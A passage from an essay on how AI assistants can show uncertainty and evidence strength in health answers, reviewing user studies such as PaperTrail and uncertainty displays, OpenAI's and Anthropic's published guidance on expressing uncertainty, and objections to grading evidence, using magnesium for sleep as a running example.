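*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel of this kind built for researchers. The system splits the answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them. Teal cards show claims from the papers that appear in the answer, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out. The red cards could be especially useful for a question like the one about magnesium, where an answer can mislead by quoting only the most favourable result.

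In the test, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about papers on Mars missions. For one draft they used PaperTrail. For the other they used an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

*reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)*

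A score of 1 means that someone left the draft as it was.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Reliance, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |

Trust in the model and usability fell significantly, but reliance and confidence did not change. People still kept most of the model's text. Many blamed the suggested limit of about 20 minutes per task and the slow system, which took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One called the interface "cluttered" on a small laptop screen.

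The reliance score doesn't distinguish someone who checked a sentence, found it correct and left it alone from someone who never checked it. The study therefore shows that the panel didn't lead to more editing, but not whether it helped people correct the right things. The panel can also miss claims. The program that extracts them found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in a set of biomedical abstracts, and 62% of the claims listed for another set of scientific papers.

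### How finely to show uncertainty

More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning, or about each word, which appeared in shades of red. Everyone could open links and search the web.

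| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the model | Right answers | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display significantly changed how many questions people got right. Marking individual words raised people's agreement with the model by about six percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. Some participants found the red words useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

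Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step reduced checking. Average link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and average web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The paper treats these figures as percentages, but they are probably clicks per question, since one of the confidence intervals runs to 103%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram of the model's reasoning instead of looking things up.

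The level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences. The word scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, while the other scores came from prompting the model to rate its confidence. Each display also looked different. The researchers chose not to correct the scores for overconfidence.

All the scores measured model confidence. Red shading on "glycinate" would mean that the model had low confidence in the word, which has little to do with whether anyone has run a trial. Evidence grades fit claims more naturally than words, because GRADE rates one outcome of one treatment at a time, which usually corresponds to a single claim.

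### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to reduce harm from mistakes. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Guidelines have the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so a user or a company building on the model can override them.

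The February version also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions with known answers but gives less guidance on magnesium, where the best answer is a confident statement that the evidence is weak.

OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises could affect how assistants present evidence. For example, the question "Which magnesium is best for sleep?" has the premise that one form is better, and a good assistant would point out that nobody has shown this.

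In the constitution for its Claude models published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to match its uncertainty to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has and to be sceptical of low-quality websites. These instructions would allow Claude to contradict the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism.

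None of these rules requires an answer to name the kind of evidence behind a claim. A model could follow them by writing "I'm fairly sure magnesium helps a little" without mentioning that the trials are small. Models also don't always follow published rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the Model Spec in 87% of its tests, compared with 72% for GPT-4o, but these figures cover the whole Model Spec, not just its guidance on uncertainty.

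Companies also have a commercial reason to leave doubts out, since in one experiment hedged answers made people less willing to use the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. In March 2026, the company announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Cutting generic caveats probably improves an answer, as long as the model keeps specific ones such as "only two small trials have measured this".

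### Labels add clutter and go unread

PaperTrail and U-Lens both support this objection. PaperTrail's users found it harder to use than ordinary links, and 8 of the 18 people who tried U-Lens thought its explanations were too long or repetitive. People using a general assistant, often on a phone, would probably be less patient than study volunteers.

Labelling only doubtful claims would reduce clutter, but readers might assume the assistant had checked everything else. Warnings on false headlines had this effect, and some U-Lens users ignored unmarked text.

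A better reply is to make fewer claims and group the remaining ones by strength of evidence. The sentence about GABA doesn't help anyone decide what to do, so the assistant could drop it. The other three could go under short headings such as "well supported", "weak evidence" and "no evidence found". The headings would show how strong the evidence is for each claim, so the claims wouldn't need separate labels. Nobody seems to have tested this layout against labels on each sentence.

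### A grade can look more precise than it is

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to agree on a verdict. Five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit, using ten trial abstracts that a search system had found for each claim. They chose between six verdicts, including "supports", "partially refutes" and "no relevant abstracts". In the final round, all five judged the same five claims, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.12).

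That figure makes the disagreement seem worse than it was. The experts chose "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of the 25 judgements, and with one verdict that common, two experts would agree at least 64% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8). All five experts agreed on three of the five claims.

In discussions, the experts often gave similar reasons for different verdicts and accepted each other's explanations as valid. This suggests that an assistant can answer the objection by showing the reason with the grade. Readers can discuss or check a label such as "Low certainty: two small trials". A label such as "evidence score: 4.2 out of 10" implies a precision that no rating method has. If careful raters differ, the assistant can give a range, such as "low to very low".

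Leaving out the grade doesn't solve the problem. People who trusted the source of the eye-protection infographic seem to have assumed that unlabelled evidence was good, which was less accurate than a rough grade would have been.

### Readers may stop checking

People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step looked things up less, and an evidence grade could have the same effect. Someone may read "high certainty" as proof that the assistant has already checked the claim.

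But checking may protect people less than the objection implies. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, the group that checked less got 64.6% of questions right, compared with 65.7% for the group that saw plain answers. One participant who reported verifying information carefully and being very confident got only half the answers right. Most people can't judge a trial's methods by opening the paper, so a reliable grade would replace a check they couldn't do well.

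This reply holds only if the grade is right. OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade without accuracy figures, so a doctor has little basis for deciding how much to rely on it. Developers should publish such figures before encouraging people to depend on a grade. They can also make checking easier by naming the main study in the label. In interviews, 10 of the 18 people who tried U-Lens said it helped them decide what to ask a model or what to look for on a web page.

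### Someone has to decide what counts as good evidence

A company that grades evidence for hundreds of millions of people has considerable power over what they believe. It could grade observational studies too harshly, favour research from rich countries or give in to political pressure. Letting official bodies grade the evidence instead doesn't remove the risk, as the health answers from America.gov show.

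But an assistant without grades also makes these decisions when it chooses which pages to use and whether to write "eases" or "may ease", and readers can't see why. Published criteria would let outsiders find and challenge a bad rule. For example, AskTrip lowers its evidence score for reviews, trials and guidelines with methodological problems, and critics can dispute that rule because the company has described it.

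Experts can also apply different standards to the same facts. One of the Reddit posts suggested pineapple juice for sinus problems. Joseph and colleagues explain that one expert might see this as a minor inaccuracy if the juice helps slowly, while another might think promoting it as a quick fix is misleading and could do harm. They recommend that systems present several expert perspectives instead of reducing them to one score.

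Giving a second perspective works well for e-cigarettes, where health bodies that know the same trials give different advice, but it would create false balance on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. The assistant therefore still has to judge whether a disagreement is serious, and it should also give its reasons for that judgement.

### Many personal questions match no study

This may be the hardest objection to answer. The 20 judgements of "no relevant abstracts" came from claims that the researchers had already filtered to remove those that trials couldn't test. Joseph and colleagues say trials may be missing because a claim doesn't involve a treatment, because a trial would be unethical or impractical, or because it would tell doctors little that they could use.

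In one post, a person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit affects two seizure medicines. No trial had tested that combination, and one may never be feasible. In another post, a person with ADHD wrote that their medication seemed to stop working in the last ten days of their menstrual cycle and that herbs were "proven" to regulate the cycle. The experts couldn't tell what "regulate" meant. They also doubted that the herbs were the real concern, since the person mainly wanted the medication to work all month, and a grade for the claim about herbs would not have addressed that.

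The 80% figure overstates how often there is no useful evidence. It comes from only five claims, and the experts saw only trial abstracts from an automatic search. A pharmacist can often answer a question about grapefruit from knowledge of how the body breaks down each drug. Joseph and colleagues also suggest using cohort studies and case reports when trials are missing, as long as the system explains their limits.

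Their main proposal is that an assistant should talk to the person before it gives a verdict, as a doctor would. It would ask about unclear terms and goals, look for evidence on the clarified question, and suggest a related question if it found nothing. If no related question had an answer either, it would decline to give a verdict. AskTrip already does part of this. When its first search finds little, it searches Google Scholar and OpenAlex, another research index. Trip Database's *Introducing Beyond Trip* (2025) explains that if the evidence is still poor, AskTrip tells the user and offers broader alternatives.

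When someone asks "Will magnesium help me sleep?", the most useful follow-up questions are those whose answers would change the advice. An assistant could ask how long the problem has lasted, because the agreement on cognitive behavioural therapy concerns long-standing insomnia. It could ask the person's age, because the earlier trials enrolled mostly older adults. It should also ask about kidney disease, because damaged kidneys clear magnesium poorly, so a supplement could be dangerous.

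Joseph and colleagues did not test this approach with patients, and they acknowledge that it would be slower and harder to offer on a large scale. Some people will leave if they get three questions instead of an answer, and others won't want to share their medical history. An assistant could reduce both problems by first giving the general answer with its evidence grade and a warning about kidney disease, then asking for the details needed to tell whether the answer applies to that person.
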